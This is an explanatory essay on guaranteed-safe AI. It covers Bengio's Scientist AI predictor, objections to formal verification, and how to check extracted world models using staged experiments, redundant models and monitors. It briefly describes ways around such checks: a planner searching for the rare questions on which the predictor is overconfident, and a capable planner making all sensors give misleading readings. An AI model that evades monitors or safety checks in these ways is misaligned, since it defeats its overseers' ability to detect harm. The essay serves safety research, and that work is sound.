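In his Scientist AI programme, Yoshua Bengio wants to train a predictor whose variables have readable meanings from the start. The programme began with a rule for acting under uncertainty, which Bengio set out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* in 2024. The AI keeps many hypotheses about the world and gives each a probability based on its simplicity and its fit to the data. It rejects an action a in context c if, for any hypothesis H,

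P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold,

where D is the data.

Suppose the warehouse records are too sparse to rule out forklifts in the shortcut. If the forklift hypothesis has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 0.02 chance of a collision, the product is 0.002. This exceeds a threshold of 0.001, so the robot has to avoid the shortcut, even though the more probable hypothesis implies that it is safe.

A false hypothesis that predicts harm only makes the AI too cautious. The dangerous error is a missing hypothesis, and Bengio notes that sampling from the network won't reveal it, because the network assigns it almost no probability.

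*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded. Its variables are statements in ordinary language, such as "a worker is injured on this crossing". The predictor estimates the probability that statement y is true given context x, written Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and an initial weighting of the hypotheses.

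Before training, the developers mark every item of data as a fact or as someone's claim. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as facts. They record nearly everything else as "this source stated X on this date", which is true even if X is false. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed treating the truth of X as one hidden cause of the claim, alongside others such as the author's intentions. In the 2026 design, the predictor must consider "X is true" as a possible cause whenever it explains a claim.

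This separates what happened from what a person would say happened, which a human simulator does not distinguish. For example, if a shift manager reports that nobody was hurt, the report is a fact about the manager. Whether anybody was hurt is a separate variable, which also has to fit medical records and absences from work. A user can then ask whether anybody was hurt, rather than what a manager would write.

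In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the programme, Bengio presents this as a partial solution. The predictor may answer "unknown" even when its network contains the answer, but with enough data and computation, its confident answers should be right. This suits a safety check, because the system can refuse to act whenever the predictor is unsure. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio would ask whether the probability of harm lies within a given range, a question that has a definite answer given the data.

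Bengio and colleagues define a failure of caution relative to a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that the share of such failures among the questions people ask falls to zero as training continues. The proof is short because they assume that the predictor converges to the posterior on those questions.

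Bengio and colleagues also assume that the best explanations of the data will rely on facts about the world, since a single fact can explain many people's claims, and that the predictor will understand statements as people intend them. They argue that an unintended meaning would fail to fit all the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions in the data, which would make the explanation longer. This preference for short explanations resembles the complexity penalty that Christiano and colleagues considered. It may work better here because the predictor learns its concepts in human language and needn't translate them from a finished network. But nothing guarantees that the predictor's internal layers will contain only concepts that language can express, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved".

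An audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, and he named this problem. He could not completely rule out that the meaning of a hidden variable might drift. He suggested tests that compare the variable's meaning with the one an ordinary language model would give it. These tests could catch a crude drift, but they would be weaker on hard cases, where an ordinary language model may itself be reproducing what people would say.

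The safety argument from Bengio and colleagues leaves two further gaps for a verifier. First, it does not cover adversarial questions. It allows overconfident answers to remain on rare questions, and a planner that searches for approved actions might find exactly those questions. Second, it does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data. The posterior can be wrong if the data are too thin, so an honest predictor could still miss the forklifts.

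Scientist AI is an alternative to extraction from existing networks. Bengio and colleagues would not start from a pretrained language model, although they think experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence.

### Objections to guarantees based on a world model

Other critics doubt that any world model, extracted or written, can support a safety guarantee. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the world is too complex. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

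A commenter under Dickson's post replied that the proposals include much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That goal requires a model of the machine and a list of sequences, but no model of the body. However, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose bounding the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection applies to that.

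Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is plausible, but it shows only that a machine could have such a model. The model might be unreadable, and people would still have to extract a readable one from it.

Dickson's second objection is that proofs are about symbols, not physical reality. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain errors in its software. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. A buyer who receives a proof about a machine also has to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

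In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro answered that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models built on it. He would also design systems to be verifiable rather than try to verify existing ones. Another participant objected that the steps from fundamental physics to engineering are local approximations that depend on measurements, and that nobody could use quantum field theory alone to work out how water freezes under pressure.

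Dickson is right that no proof about the physical world holds without assumptions. But the bound in guaranteed-safe AI is relative to a model, and the ACAS X proofs show that such a bound can be useful when people understand the mechanics and state the conditions. Because the bound depends on assumptions, inspections and measurements have to be part of the guarantee.

The third objection concerns unknown software flaws. One participant in the same discussion imagined a program that sends a series of harmless-looking requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an undiscovered flaw. It seems the world model could rule this out only if it contained the code of every server the program might reach, including the flaws.

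With a sound over-approximation, the verifier can guard against the flaw without finding it. The model can assume that any server might fail in any way if it receives a request outside a small, well-understood set. The verifier then rejects every action that might trigger the flaw. As with unpredictable workers in the warehouse, it also rejects a great deal of useful work. Omohundro would reduce this loss by replacing vulnerable infrastructure with verified software and hardware, though he expects the transition to be difficult.

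### Assumptions that nobody chose

Much like Ammann, Dalrymple and colleagues answer all such objections by arguing that other approaches to safety also rest on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. They add that if nobody can model a system well enough to show that it is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means either.

The reply works well for a model that people wrote. A pilot can read the ACAS X model's minimum acceleration and object that tired crews react more gently, and the modellers can then explain or change the number.

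An extracted table might give a 0.0002 probability of moving from "crossing" to "person harmed". The number is explicit, but nobody chose it or can give a reason for it. The most important assumption, that the label "person harmed" corresponds to a person being harmed, doesn't appear in the table. Whether it holds depends on how the researchers trained a probe or how the agent understood a question. Extraction can therefore move a hidden assumption from the network into the labels, where a reader is less likely to suspect it.

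The reply is stronger if the extraction produces a short rule. Astronomers can examine the formula for dark matter halos term by term and ask why a halo's surroundings should depend on its mass in that way. A world model that a language model wrote as code is an intermediate case. People can read each line, but some lines may contain assumptions that nobody made deliberately, so an audit has to look for them.

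### Catching errors after extraction

Experiments are the most direct check, provided they distinguish a variable's intended meaning from its likely substitutes. In the warehouse, researchers could place a crash-test dummy where the cameras can't see it, let the robot hit it at low speed, and check whether "person unharmed" changes. They would know what happened because they arranged it. Ordinary held-out data would be much less informative, because it would be recorded by the same cameras and labelled by the same staff. But people can stage only the failures they can imagine, which is the same limit Christiano and colleagues found for human tricksters.

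Researchers could also extract two models from separately trained networks and investigate every disagreement. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a standard calculation from safety engineering, in which two components that each fail independently at most once in n cases will both fail at most once in n² cases. If their misses were independent, two models that each miss 1% of dangerous situations would both miss only one in 10,000. But if half of each model's misses come from the same blind spots in the cameras, both will miss at least one in 200. Models that learned from the same reviewers' labels may agree perfectly and share the same mistake, so the labels should come from different sources, such as camera footage for one model and medical records for the other.

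Scientific models provide a check that doesn't depend on the network. At constant deceleration, for example, doubling a robot's speed quadruples its braking distance. If an extracted model predicts an increase from 1 metre to only 2.5, people should find out why before they use it. Bengio would go further and make sure the AI considers every theory in the scientific literature. If a plausible human theory predicts harm, the AI's hypotheses should then include that prediction. He concedes that this leaves out dangers that human theories also miss. It is also least helpful in areas where scientists have no good theory, which are the areas where extraction has the most promise.

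The monitoring and backup system that Ammann proposes has to detect the remaining errors during use. A backup controller must then take over, because a car on a motorway still needs steering after its main controller is switched off. In Dalrymple and colleagues' autonomous vehicle example, the backup has a smaller safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions, which can still hold when the main model fails.

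How soon a monitor detects an error depends on how common the mispredicted event is. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will have to brake hard on 1% of crossings, but the true figure is 3%. Over 300 crossings, the model predicts about three hard stops, but the robot will typically make nine. If the model were right, nine or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so calling in the backup is justified. For a collision that should happen once in 5,000 crossings, the monitor may have no sign of an error until a collision occurs. Monitors should therefore watch for frequent events that tend to precede accidents.

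A monitor of this kind would not have saved the diamond, because the camera showed an untouched diamond, exactly as the model predicted. Monitoring can expose a wrong prediction, but not a wrong label on a correct prediction. Detecting a wrong label requires a measurement that the label doesn't depend on, such as a reading from a force sensor in the robot's bumper. Christiano and colleagues also think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on this approach, because a sufficiently capable planner might find actions that make all the sensors give misleading readings.
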